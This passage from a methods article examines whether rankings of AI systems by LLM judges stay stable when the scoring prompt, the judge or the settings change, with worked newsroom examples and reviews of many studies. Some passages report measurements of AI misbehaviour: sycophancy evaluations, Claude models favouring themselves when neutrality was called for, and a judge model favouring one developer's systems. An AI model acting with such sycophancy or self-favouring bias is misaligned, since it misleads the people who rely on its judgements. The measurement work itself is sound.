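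This is good evidence that rankings can stay stable despite heavy disagreement about single items, but it makes relying on one scoring prompt look safer than it is. In Voorhees's study, each answer key mixed the opinions of many assessors, because a different person could judge each topic. One assessor's odd idea of relevance therefore affected only some topics. A scoring prompt applies to every item, so its oddities don't average out in this way. The newsroom could copy the TREC design without any extra scoring by picking one of its prompts at random for each article and using it to score all five systems' summaries of that article. The averages would then reflect all the prompts instead of one.

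Parry and colleagues repeated the study on a test collection from 2019 that is still widely used. Eight researchers rejudged documents for 43 queries on a four-level scale, with two researchers per query. This was a harder test because the original queries came without a description of what the searcher wanted. One annotator read a query about speech problems in cerebral palsy as coming from a worried sibling, while another imagined a medical reader and rejected almost every document. On the four-level scale, overlap with the original judgments was only 0.11 to 0.19. The rankings still held, with a mean tau of 0.879 when only the new judgments counted and 0.897 when the answer keys also used the original ones.

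The changes in rank were largest for systems that used large language models or had learned from them. Systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search fell significantly in rank, but they were more stable when they reordered the results of a neural search system. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the order in which these models receive the documents influences them. They also found that some pairs of systems often changed places even though they were far apart on average.

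A mean tau near 0.9 can therefore hide a consistent disadvantage for one type of system. If one of the newsroom's five programs wrote in an unusual style, its rank could depend heavily on the prompt even though the average over all pairs was high. Parry and colleagues counted how often each pair of systems swapped order across 10,000 sampled answer keys, and an evaluator with many prompts can count swaps across prompts in the same way.

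### Country rankings and the choice of weights

Organisations that rank countries on technology, competitiveness or the environment combine several statistics into one index, so they have to decide how much each statistic counts. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes all such weights as value judgements, including equal weights. Equal weighting is the most common choice, but the handbook warns that it can hide a lack of agreement on a better alternative.

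The handbook's illustrative data for the Technology Achievement Index show how changing one weight can reverse a ranking. Finland and Japan each have scores from 0 to 100 on eight indicators. Japan scores 100 for patents and Finland only 19, but Finland is far ahead on university education and internet use. With equal weights, Finland averages 74.5 and Japan 69.9. If patents counted double, Japan would lead by 73.2 to 68.3.

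Experts can settle the weights by negotiation. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points over the indicators, giving more to those that matter more. According to the OECD handbook, this is workable for up to about a dozen indicators, beyond which the task becomes too taxing. The method also needs some shared basis, such as a national policy, which is often missing between countries or leads to contradictory answers.

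Negotiated weights may not have the influence that the negotiators intended. If two indicators in a country ranking rise and fall together, whatever they have in common counts twice. *Ratings and Rankings*, a study of published indices, finds that correlations between indicators usually make it impossible to choose weights that give each indicator its stated importance. Similarly, people who write a rubric can agree that clarity and accuracy should count equally, but they would still have to check whether the judge's overall scores depend equally on both.

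The other way is to vary the choices and see how far the ranks move. The handbook suggests leaving out indicators one at a time, changing how the statistics are put on a common scale, and trying different weights and different rules for combining them. Analysts can then publish a range for each country instead of a single rank. They can also calculate how much narrower a country's range would be if one source of uncertainty, such as the weights, were removed. For the newsroom's systems, the ranges over the three prompts would be:

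| System | Range of ranks |
|---|---|
| A | 1–2 |
| B | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 |
| D | 4 |
| E | 5 |

This range is easier to understand than a value of W, and it shows the editors what they still need to discuss. They can reject D and E without agreeing on anything more. To choose between A and B, they have to look at the criteria in prompt 3 and decide whether they care about them.

According to the handbook, robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index, because a sound theory of what the index measures has to come first. The handbook still recommends robustness tests, partly because a surprising result can expose a flaw in the theory.

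### Is a stable ranking the mark of a good setup?

An evaluator could also use rank stability to evaluate the whole pipeline, preferring the judge and prompt that give the most stable order. Stability is attractive because it is easy to measure and needs no human labels. It also addresses the objection that another reasonable prompt might have produced a different winner.

A plain claim such as "A writes more coherent summaries than B" requires the ranking to stay the same across equally good prompts for coherence, though not across prompts that measure something else. If two good coherence prompts put the systems in opposite orders, the claim depends on a choice that the reader doesn't know about. The evaluator can still make a narrower claim by naming the prompt. "A beats B under the industry's standard rubric" can be true and useful even if B wins under other rubrics.

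A ranking that holds across prompts can still be wrong, because the judge can make the same error under every prompt. Suppose D writes the longest summaries, and the judge adds 2.5 points for their length under each prompt. D's averages rise from 5.9, 4.8 and 5.5 to 8.4, 7.3 and 8.0, and it moves from fourth place to first under all three prompts. Without the bonus, the winner changed with the prompt, so a newsroom that checked only whether the winner changed would prefer the biased judge. Resampling the articles wouldn't reveal the error, since D would win in almost every resample.

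The newsroom could catch this error by adding empty sentences to some summaries and checking whether their scores rise, or by comparing the ranking with people's scores for a small sample. Both checks require someone to have thought about what counts as coherence.

The same problem makes it risky to choose a judge for its stable rankings, because this can favor judges that follow the rubric less closely. A judge that relies on an obvious surface feature such as length will often be more stable than one that follows the rubric, since rewording the rubric doesn't change how long the summaries are.

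Stability also depends on which systems happen to be in the comparison. Seven of the ten pairs in the newsroom's example involve D or E, and those pairs never change order. Without D and E, the same scores look much less stable. Adding five hopeless programs that always come last has the opposite effect:

| Systems compared | Tau, prompts 1 and 2 | Tau, prompts 1 and 3 | Tau, prompts 2 and 3 | Kendall's W |
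|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| A to E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| A to E and five hopeless programs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The scores of A, B and C are identical in every row, and the newsroom is equally unsure in each case which of them to buy. A developer who wanted to advertise a robust benchmark could raise its tau just by including a few very weak models.

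Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If all the systems are equally good, their order is random, and tau between two excellent prompts will be close to zero. This is probably what happened on the reading-comprehension questions that Subasic and colleagues tested. In such a case, a low tau is not evidence against the prompts, because the systems have hardly any real order to detect. The right conclusion is that the systems are tied, and the evaluator can support it by showing that the gaps between them are small under every prompt.

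A partial remedy is to count only the pairs whose scores differ by more than sampling error under the original prompt. In the newsroom's example, this drops B and C, which are only 0.1 apart. Prompt 2 then agrees with prompt 1 on all nine remaining pairs, and prompt 3 agrees on eight, all except A and B. Near-ties no longer lower the agreement rate, but easy pairs still raise it, so the evaluator still has to report whether the top of the ranking changes.

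### Where the cut-off of 0.9 comes from

Evaluators like to have a threshold above which they can call a ranking stable. In search-engine research, it is usually a tau of 0.9. Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers often treat two rankings that reach this threshold as "effectively equivalent" and accept a new method on that basis. Their example of the ten best systems shows why this is unsafe, since its tau of 0.898 is just below the threshold. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, also report that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

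A tau of 0.9 means that two rankings agree on 95% of pairs, and how demanding that is depends on the number of systems:

| Systems | Pairs | Discordant pairs allowed at a tau of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 2 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 61 |

With six systems or fewer, only identical rankings pass. The newsroom would fail if B and C swapped places, even if they were practically tied. A leaderboard with 50 systems would pass with 61 pairs in the wrong order, which could include all 45 pairs among the top ten.

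A significance test, which might seem less arbitrary than a fixed cut-off, usually calculates how often two random orderings would agree at least as well as the observed ones. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, gives the example of two experts ranking four wines. Four of the 24 possible orders give a tau of at least 0.67, so the experts would agree that well by chance 17% of the time. Only perfect agreement, with a probability of 1 in 24, passes the 5% level. With five systems, a tau of 0.8 just passes, but 0.6 does not.

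However, passing the test doesn't show that the prompts agree closely enough for the newsroom's purpose. It shows only that the two rankings are related, which anyone would expect from two sensible prompts for the same construct applied to the same texts. Carterette, who studied this use of tau in search evaluation, argues that correlations between the systems themselves practically guarantee a positive and significant result.

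An evaluator can base a more useful standard on the decision the newsroom has to make. If the newsroom will buy the best program, it can require that the program it picks wins under every prompt, or that it never trails the winner by enough for the editors to notice. If editors would not notice a difference of 0.2 points, A meets the second requirement, because it wins under prompts 1 and 2 and trails B by only 0.1 under prompt 3. B fails, because it trails A by 0.7 under prompt 2. The 0.2 threshold is a judgement too, but the editors can check it by reading pairs of summaries whose scores differ by that much, which they can't do with a tau of 0.9.

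## What experiments show about rankings under different prompts

Subasic and colleagues ranked the same four systems under five wordings of a scoring prompt, so their experiment is the closest to the newsroom's problem. Most other experiments measure something slightly different, such as how far a judge's marks differ from a teacher's, so they provide only indirect evidence about rankings.

### Five paraphrases and four systems

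Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each default prompt, and people checked that they kept the original meaning. Three annotators rated whether pairs of prompts described the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, so some prompts may have differed in meaning. Five judge models then scored items from 12 datasets. Not every prompt suits every dataset, so there were 33 combinations of dataset and scored quality, each with 25 pairings of judge and prompt.

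The paper gives two figures for how well the five wordings agreed on single items. In the text, Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters, falls from 0.89 for repeat runs of an unchanged prompt to 0.24 for paraphrases. The detailed table averages 0.40 for paraphrases. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the table omits the prompts for summaries, and the 0.24 may also include disagreement between judge models. The 0.40 is better to cite because readers can see which eight qualities and five judges it covers. By either figure, agreement was far lower across paraphrases than across repeat runs.

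Agreement also varied a lot between tasks and judges. It averaged 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence, but 0.26 for the yes-or-no question of whether a dialogue reply is good. Agreement on the correctness of answers was 0.85 for the judge gpt-oss-120B but only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

Subasic and colleagues gave the same paraphrases to ten paid annotators, whose reported kappa was 0.80, and concluded that judges are much less robust than people. That comparison may be unfair because they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. If the original scale started at −1, the annotators' ordinary kappa was 0.60.

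In the ranking test, one judge scored the output of GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each result covers 100 items and is an average over three samples. Four systems form only six pairs, so each tau corresponds to an average number of pairs that two prompt wordings rank in opposite orders.

| Task | Average tau | Pairs in opposite orders, out of 6 | Changes of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
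| General quality, everyday dialogues | 1.00 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue quality, topical conversations | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
| General quality, dialogues with personas | 0.80 | 0.6 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 1.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of reading-comprehension answers | 0.18 | 2.5 | 3 of 4 |

Two random rankings of the systems would disagree on three pairs on average, so 2.5 is close to the level expected by chance. On those questions, GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

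Subasic and colleagues conclude that paraphrases disturb rankings more on objective tasks than on subjective ones. Five results are too few to support this, especially since only one comes from a clearly objective task. The two rows for general quality also show that a ranking's stability depends on more than the prompt. With the same prompts and systems, tau was 1.00 on one set of dialogues and 0.80 on the other.

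Near-ties are still a more likely explanation for the unstable order on reading comprehension, but the published results can't confirm it. The paper reports the systems' ranks but not the gaps between their average scores, and it doesn't rank them under repeat runs of one prompt. Readers therefore can't tell whether the wording favoured particular systems or whether the systems were so close that any small disturbance would have changed their order.

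The wording still made almost no difference to how well the judges matched people. The default prompts and the best paraphrases all had correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 with human scores. In resamples of the data, the default came first 5% to 24% of the time, compared with about 20% for each of five equally good prompts.

Wordings can disagree a lot with one another and still match human scores equally well. If two prompts each correlate at 0.45 with human scores, their correlation with each other could be anything from about −0.6 to 1. The wordings seem to make partly different mistakes, which would explain why averaging all five raised the correlation with human scores to about 0.54.

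A reader could not have told from the paraphrases which ones would cause problems. Prompts closer in meaning, by a standard software measure of similarity, did not produce more similar scores. The researchers examined six style features, including the role a prompt assigns to the judge and the layout of the criteria, and none consistently raised agreement between judges.

### Prompts from independent authors

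Paraphrases by a single language model probably resemble one another more than prompts by separate teams do. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) tested prompts written independently by 15 language models and 15 people who had published research on search. Each wrote three prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a query: one for a yes-or-no answer, one for a scale from 0 to 3, and one for choosing between two passages.

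The researchers used 72 of the 90 prompts. Three judges (GPT-4o and two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) applied them to passages that TREC's assessors had already labelled.

Prompts written by people varied far more in how well they worked than prompts written by language models. When GPT-4o chose between two passages, it picked the one people preferred in 84.9% of cases on average with the language models' prompts, with almost no spread between prompts. With the people's prompts, the average was 57.8% and the standard deviation was about 37 percentage points. Given that spread, GPT-4o must have picked the preferred passage in only about a quarter of cases or fewer with at least one of the people's prompts.

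Such a low figure suggests that the prompt failed, rather than that it defined relevance differently. For instance, GPT-4o might have always picked the passage shown first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent choices as ties, so those choices would never have matched the human preference.

The paper's text and table conflict on how sensitive each scale is to the prompt. The text describes the 0-to-3 scale as highly sensitive and the other two formats as the least sensitive. In the table, however, the variance in agreement is at most 0.005 for the 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.041 to 0.098 for the yes-or-no prompts written by people. The low variance means little for the two small judges, because their average agreement with human labels on that scale was so poor (a kappa of about 0.10 at most) that a bad prompt could hardly make it worse. But GPT-4o shows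 the same pattern with a kappa of 0.215, so the study doesn't establish that a graded scale is riskier.

Arabzadeh and Clarke compared labels but did not rank search systems. A competition called LLMJudge did both. Teams wrote their own prompts and chose their own judge models, so the results reflect changes of prompt and judge together. According to *Report on the 1st Workshop on Large Language Model for Evaluation* (2024), the entries varied considerably in how well their labels matched human ones, but much less in how well they reproduced the human-based ranking of systems. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports that the test used only 25 queries, ten of them written by language models.

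Voorhees found the same pattern with human assessors. It is only partly reassuring, because even very poor labels can preserve much of a ranking of search systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a deliberately naive method that keeps an initial set of 256 human judgments and marks every other document as irrelevant. Its labels agreed with people's less than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34. The resulting ranking of systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from complete human labels on two measures of search quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats as an open question whether language-model judges can tell the best systems apart when the differences are small.

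### Essays, summaries and haikus

Larger changes to a prompt can shift scores a long way, but a large shift doesn't have to change anyone's rank. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* tests 27 prompt designs on each of three recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The designs combine three choices with three options each:

- The judge receives no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
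- It receives no information about how marks are usually distributed, the usual distribution, or the distribution and a warning that language models bunch their marks together.
- It gives a mark directly, assesses several aspects first, or chooses a grade band and then a mark within it.

The judges marked 153 psychology essays from three UK universities on a percentage scale. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.84 marks (root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses), and the worst had 10.94. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 6.95.

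The error figures can't establish the paper's conclusion that a badly chosen prompt destroys information that a trivial rule would preserve. A judge that marked every essay exactly 8 points too low would have an error of 8, which is larger than the trivial rule's, but it would still rank the essays perfectly.

The gap between best and worst also overstates the effect of the prompt. At all three universities, the best and worst results came from different models, so part of the gap is due to the model. The researchers also picked the best and worst of many combinations using the same essays they used to measure the error. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the gap and have set aside 611 other essays for a later test.

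There is better evidence that different models respond to different parts of the prompt. For Gemini, the detail of the rubric explained 57% of the variation in error between prompt designs. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the method of reaching a mark explained the most, at 35% and 32%. These percentages are imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 8% to 60%), but they are a good reason not to use prompt advice developed on another model.

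Li and colleagues made a much smaller edit, and agreement with human scores mostly held even though many scores moved by a point. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because their count treats agreement as unchanged whenever both prompts miss the human score. For example, if a person gave a summary a 2 and the judge's score fell from 4 to 3, that item counted as unchanged.

Their measure suited their purpose of predicting which judges would be reliable on each text and selecting a panel accordingly. On average, 3.5 of the 4 judges on a panel stayed the same after the edit. The experiment did not compare systems, so it does not show whether the changed scores favoured one system over another, which the newsroom would need to know.

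In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project had a model compare haikus in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players from their wins and losses. Changing only the prompt template for the comparisons changed the ranking considerably.

The essay reports the change as a "crossover score" of 66, where lower is better, but does not give the score's range or the result of a repeat run. The haikus may also have been close in quality, so it is hard to say how serious the change in ranking was. One plausible cause is that judges favor a response because of its position. Across eight models, judges chose the second of two responses about 61% of the time, and small changes to the wording or the labels could shift that preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more.

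In another of Padolsey's tests, the same item received an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. A shift that large would invalidate a comparison of averages but wouldn't necessarily change a ranking.

Rankings of individual texts change more easily than rankings of systems, because each position depends on very few scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked several responses to each question twice, once with the rubric's score options in a fixed order and once with a balanced order. Across 18 combinations of judge and dataset, the average tau between the two rankings was 0.65 to 0.85, and the top response changed on 15% to 41% of questions. The choice of prompt is therefore a greater concern when using a judge to pick the best of several drafts than when comparing averages over hundreds of articles.

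### Bloom and the settings around the judge

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from Anthropic for testing how often a model shows a behaviour such as sycophancy. Language models invent scenarios and act them out with the tested model, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. In one case study, the researchers ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured themselves in decisions that called for neutrality. They repeated the evaluation under different settings and used Kendall's W to measure how stable the ranking was, but they changed parts of the pipeline other than the scoring prompt.

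| Setting | Versions | Kendall's W | Average Spearman correlation implied by W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length of the conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the evaluator | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

None of these settings changes the wording of the scoring prompt. The examples and the length of the conversation change the transcripts that the judge scores. The reasoning setting probably does too, because the evaluator also writes and acts out the scenarios. Bloom is therefore evidence about how robust the entire pipeline is, rather than the judge alone.

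Gupta and colleagues describe the rankings as mostly robust to the first two settings and note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked last, or least biased, in nearly all configurations. That result alone could account for all of the stability. If one of four models always ranks last and the other three fall in a random order, the average Spearman correlation is 0.60, slightly higher than either figure in the table. The data therefore support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but show no sign of a stable order among the other three.

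Even Sonnet 4.5's rank was less stable when the reasoning effort changed. W would have been at least 0.60 if Sonnet 4.5 had come last at all four effort levels, but it was 0.38, so the model must have ranked higher at one or more of them.

### Experiments that varied a different prompt

*Flaw or Artifact?* ranked four open models under 12 prompts on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The average rank correlation between prompts was 0.31 with an older automatic scoring method and 0.92 with a language model as the judge. The 12 prompts went to the tested models while the judge's own prompt stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether rankings are stable when the judge's prompt changes. The judge also had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing, which is much easier than rating coherence.

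The correlation of 0.92 was also the highest among the three multiple-choice tests. For the same four models, using a judge raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.74 on a second test and from 0.15 to 0.50 on a third. On mathematics problems, where the automatic method could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with or without a judge. *JudgeSense* points out that someone still has to measure how much instability the judge itself adds.

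The same limit applies to the five-day "fuzzing" project. It reworded only two or three basic requests per test and kept the judges' prompts fixed, so its inconsistent results are no evidence about whether the wording of a judge's prompt matters.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models recognise when they are taking a test, used GPT-5.4 to score 30,000 outputs twice, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt used a scale from 0 to 3 and told the judge to choose the lower score when uncertain, while the second used a looser rubric and a scale from 0 to 100. The study tested whether a probe, which reads a signal from a model's internal activity, could predict these scores. It did no better than a random signal under either prompt.

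Changing both the scale and the criteria is a demanding test of most conclusions, but less so of a finding of no relationship, because a judge that scored at random would have produced that finding under both prompts.

### What separates stable rankings from unstable ones

The size of the gap between systems probably explains more of these results than any feature of the prompt does. The clearest example is *Pander Score* (2026), a measure of sycophancy, although it varied the judge rather than the wording. Recalculating the scores with each of its judges alone preserved the order of the tested models except where they were statistically tied. Using a judge from a third developer also reversed no statistically significant difference, though some differences stopped being significant. Rankings were least stable where ties were likely, such as on the reading-comprehension questions, and Yagubyan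 found many changed verdicts on responses chosen to be close in quality. A clear gap is less likely to preserve the ranking when the new prompt changes the definition of what is being measured, as the rank changes under Young's classifiers show.

The type of task matters partly because narrow criteria leave the judge less to interpret. In *Omni-Workspace* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that do office work, rubrics break each task into small checks. Judges from three developers agreed on 93% to 95% of the checks, and their rankings of the tested models had a tau of 0.95 to 0.97. Some of the agreement between rankings came from automatic checks, which involved no judge but counted towards the same totals. Narrow criteria also don't make a ranking stable when models are nearly tied. Whether a reading-comprehension answer is correct is a fairly narrow question, but it produced the least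 stable ranking.

The evidence about scales is mixed. The coherence results in *JudgeSense* showed that a longer scale gives individual scores more room to change. But Subasic and colleagues found slightly lower chance-corrected agreement on yes-or-no questions (0.21) than on longer scales (0.28). In the most direct test of rankings, from the paper on research-level mathematics, changing the scale barely affected the order of the solutions. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for most of the qualities people ask judges to score, which are less well defined than mathematical correctness.

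Changing the judge can alter a ranking substantially even when the prompt stays the same. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges the same prompt and 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses on which users had already voted. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one from the votes. Kendall's tau was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for two larger Claude models, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the voters.

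The votes record which responses users liked, not which were correct, so the cheaper judges weren't necessarily better. With only nine systems, tau alone can't show whether a judge's disagreements with voters were random or systematic. But Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did.

Stronger judges may be less sensitive to wording. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in seven languages, compares three scoring prompts using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight. The average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point between prompts. But for a given combination of judge, language and criterion, the best and worst prompts typically differed by 5.5 to 9.6 points.

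The effect of the prompt also depended on the language of the texts. Averaged over judges and criteria, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 1.0 to 1.5 points in English, Spanish and Norwegian, but 4.2 points in Urdu. A newsroom that publishes in Urdu therefore has more reason to test its prompt's wording than one that publishes in English, even if both use the same judge.

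## When scores feed a pass mark, a rate or a statistical test

Suppose the newsroom decides to license every program whose summaries average at least 6.5, instead of buying only the best one. With the same invented averages for its five systems, the result depends heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Systems that pass | Averages of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 7.8, 7.4, 7.3 |
| 2 | A | 6.9, 6.2, 6.4 |
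| 3 | A, B and C | 7.5, 7.6, 7.1 |

Prompts 1 and 2 rank the systems almost identically, but prompt 2 lowers every average by about a point, which is enough to put systems B and C below the pass mark.

A pass mark therefore makes sense only with the prompt it was chosen for. To set an equivalent mark for another prompt, the editors could pick 30 summaries they consider barely acceptable and score them under both prompts. If those summaries average 6.5 under prompt 1 and 5.5 under prompt 2, the pass mark for prompt 2 should be 5.5. A, B and C then pass under both. The editors still have to agree on what counts as barely acceptable, and running more prompts won't settle that.

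### Reported rates

A rate such as "the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more" applies a pass mark to every item. Suppose a judge scores 100 transcripts for sycophancy from 1 to 10, and 12 score exactly 7 while 8 score higher. The rate is 20%. If a new prompt makes every score one point lower, the rate falls to 8%, although the transcripts stay in the same order. The more items score at or just above the cut-off, the more a small increase in strictness lowers the rate.

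The same shift can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 20 of model X's 100 transcripts score 7 and none score higher, while 12 of model Y's 100 score 9 and the rest score well below 7. At a cut-off of 7, X has the higher rate, 20% against 12%. If every score drops by a point, X's rate falls to zero and Y's stays at 12%. The gap between their average scores doesn't change, so the ranking by average can stay the same while the ranking by rate reverses. Evaluators who report a rate should give it under each prompt and at neighbouring cut-offs, such as 6 and 8.

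Some of the uncertainty in a rate comes from items that the rubric leaves ambiguous. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose reporting the rate as a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous item as a no, and the upper end counts every one as a yes. If 150 of 1,000 transcripts are clearly sycophantic and 80 are ambiguous, the rate is between 15% and 23%.

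People can't usually read every transcript to find the ambiguous ones, so Nakamura and colleagues flag those on which several language models disagree, then correct the count with a random sample that people have reviewed. Suppose the models flag 60 of the 1,000 transcripts. Reviewers read 200 at random and find 20 ambiguous ones, where the models had flagged only 12. The 8 extra cases represent about 40 in the full set, so the estimate rises to 100 and the range becomes 10 percentage points wide. Reviewers should mark a transcript as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, because missing ambiguous transcripts makes the range too narrow.

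### How labelling errors bias a comparison

Researchers often use a judge's labels to test whether two groups differ. Suppose the newsroom wants to know whether its political summaries mislead readers more often than its sports summaries. It has 1,000 of each, and careful readers would call 200 in each group misleading. The judge labels every political summary correctly but misses 50 of the misleading sports summaries, perhaps because all the examples in the prompt are political.

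The judge and the readers agree on 1,950 of 2,000 labels, or 97.5%. Yet the judge labels 20% of politics summaries and 15% of sport summaries as misleading. This difference would be statistically significant in a standard test, with a p-value of about 0.003. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal.

A regression gives the same false result. Let y be 1 for a misleading summary and 0 otherwise, and let x be 1 for politics and 0 for sport. The regression fits the line:

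y = a + bx

The coefficient b is the difference between the two rates. It should be zero, but the judge's labels make it 0.05. If an error is the judge's label minus the correct one, then:

bias in b = average error for politics − average error for sport = 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05

High average agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because it doesn't show which group the errors fall in. If the judge had missed 25 misleading summaries in each group, it would have agreed with the readers just as often, but both rates would have been 17.5% and the coefficient would have been zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that imperfect labels, no matter how accurate they appear, can bias regression coefficients.

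*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows in a simulation that a more accurate judge can produce a worse estimate. The simulation has 10,000 patient records and three judges that label whether each record mentions a harmful reaction. The patients took either a new drug or an older one, and the new drug's true effect was 1.00 on the scale of the regression.

| Judge's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
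|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random errors shrink the measured effect because they make the two groups look more alike. Errors concentrated in one group can shrink it further or exaggerate it, depending on which group it is.

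Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' writing from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. With the original human scores, the programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44. With eight language models as judges, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The judge whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, gave only a modest estimate, while a judge with a correlation of 0.65 gave the estimate closest to the original. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit from the programme.

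In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, scores from two of eight judges reversed the original finding that reports linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Both reanalyses varied the judge but not the prompt, so they show how much a finding depends on the pattern of errors in the scores, but not how much rewording the prompt changes that pattern.

### A test of 2,361 hypotheses

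In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model's labels lead to a different conclusion than human labels do. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For each task, they wrote hypotheses that compare two groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing statements than Labour ones.

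They then had 18 models label the texts at temperature 0, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. Some prompts came from earlier studies, and others were paraphrases or new prompts based on the original guidelines. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

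The headline error rates run from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, they missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%, for a total of 36%. The average of 26% and 36% is 31%. Random labels would have an error rate of about 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance.

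The error rates depend on treating the human result as correct. Baumann and colleagues count an error if the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, although the two results are almost identical. They report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models they tested are also well behind current ones. Better models may make fewer errors, but the gains were already slowing. Llama's error rate fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion, and only to 32% at 70 billion.

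To find out what predicts a wrong conclusion, the researchers fitted another regression across all the combinations:

| Predictor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the test found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| Labelling task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| Labelling accuracy | 7.7% |
| Model | 2.5% |
| Different effects of accuracy by task or model | 2.0% |
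| Whether the prompt included examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or brief | 0.01% |

Error rates were highest near the threshold, where they approached 70%. High accuracy helped on average, but on one task, some labels with an accuracy score of 0.93 out of 1 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

In the table, the choice of model appears to matter more than the prompt, but the table gives little evidence about wording because neither of its two prompt features distinguishes one paraphrase from another. A paraphrase that causes an error in one test and prevents an error in another would have no average effect, so this kind of regression couldn't detect it. A better prompt may also raise accuracy, which has its own row, so some of the prompt's effect may be counted there. All the predictors together explain only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion is wrong.

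Baumann and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models' labels misled. But they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was perfect on most of the tasks where it could be measured. With so little variation in agreement, a correlation would have been hard to detect even if one existed.

When the researchers used 100 human labels and no model labels, they found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% when they used the models' labels without correcting for errors. But a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that estimate the models' errors from a human-labelled sample brought the rate of false differences close to the intended 5%, but they could also raise the rate of missed or reversed real differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

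### Sixty-four versions of a labelling prompt

Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic about language-model labels. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 models and three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61 (Krippendorff's alpha), and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average agreement was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

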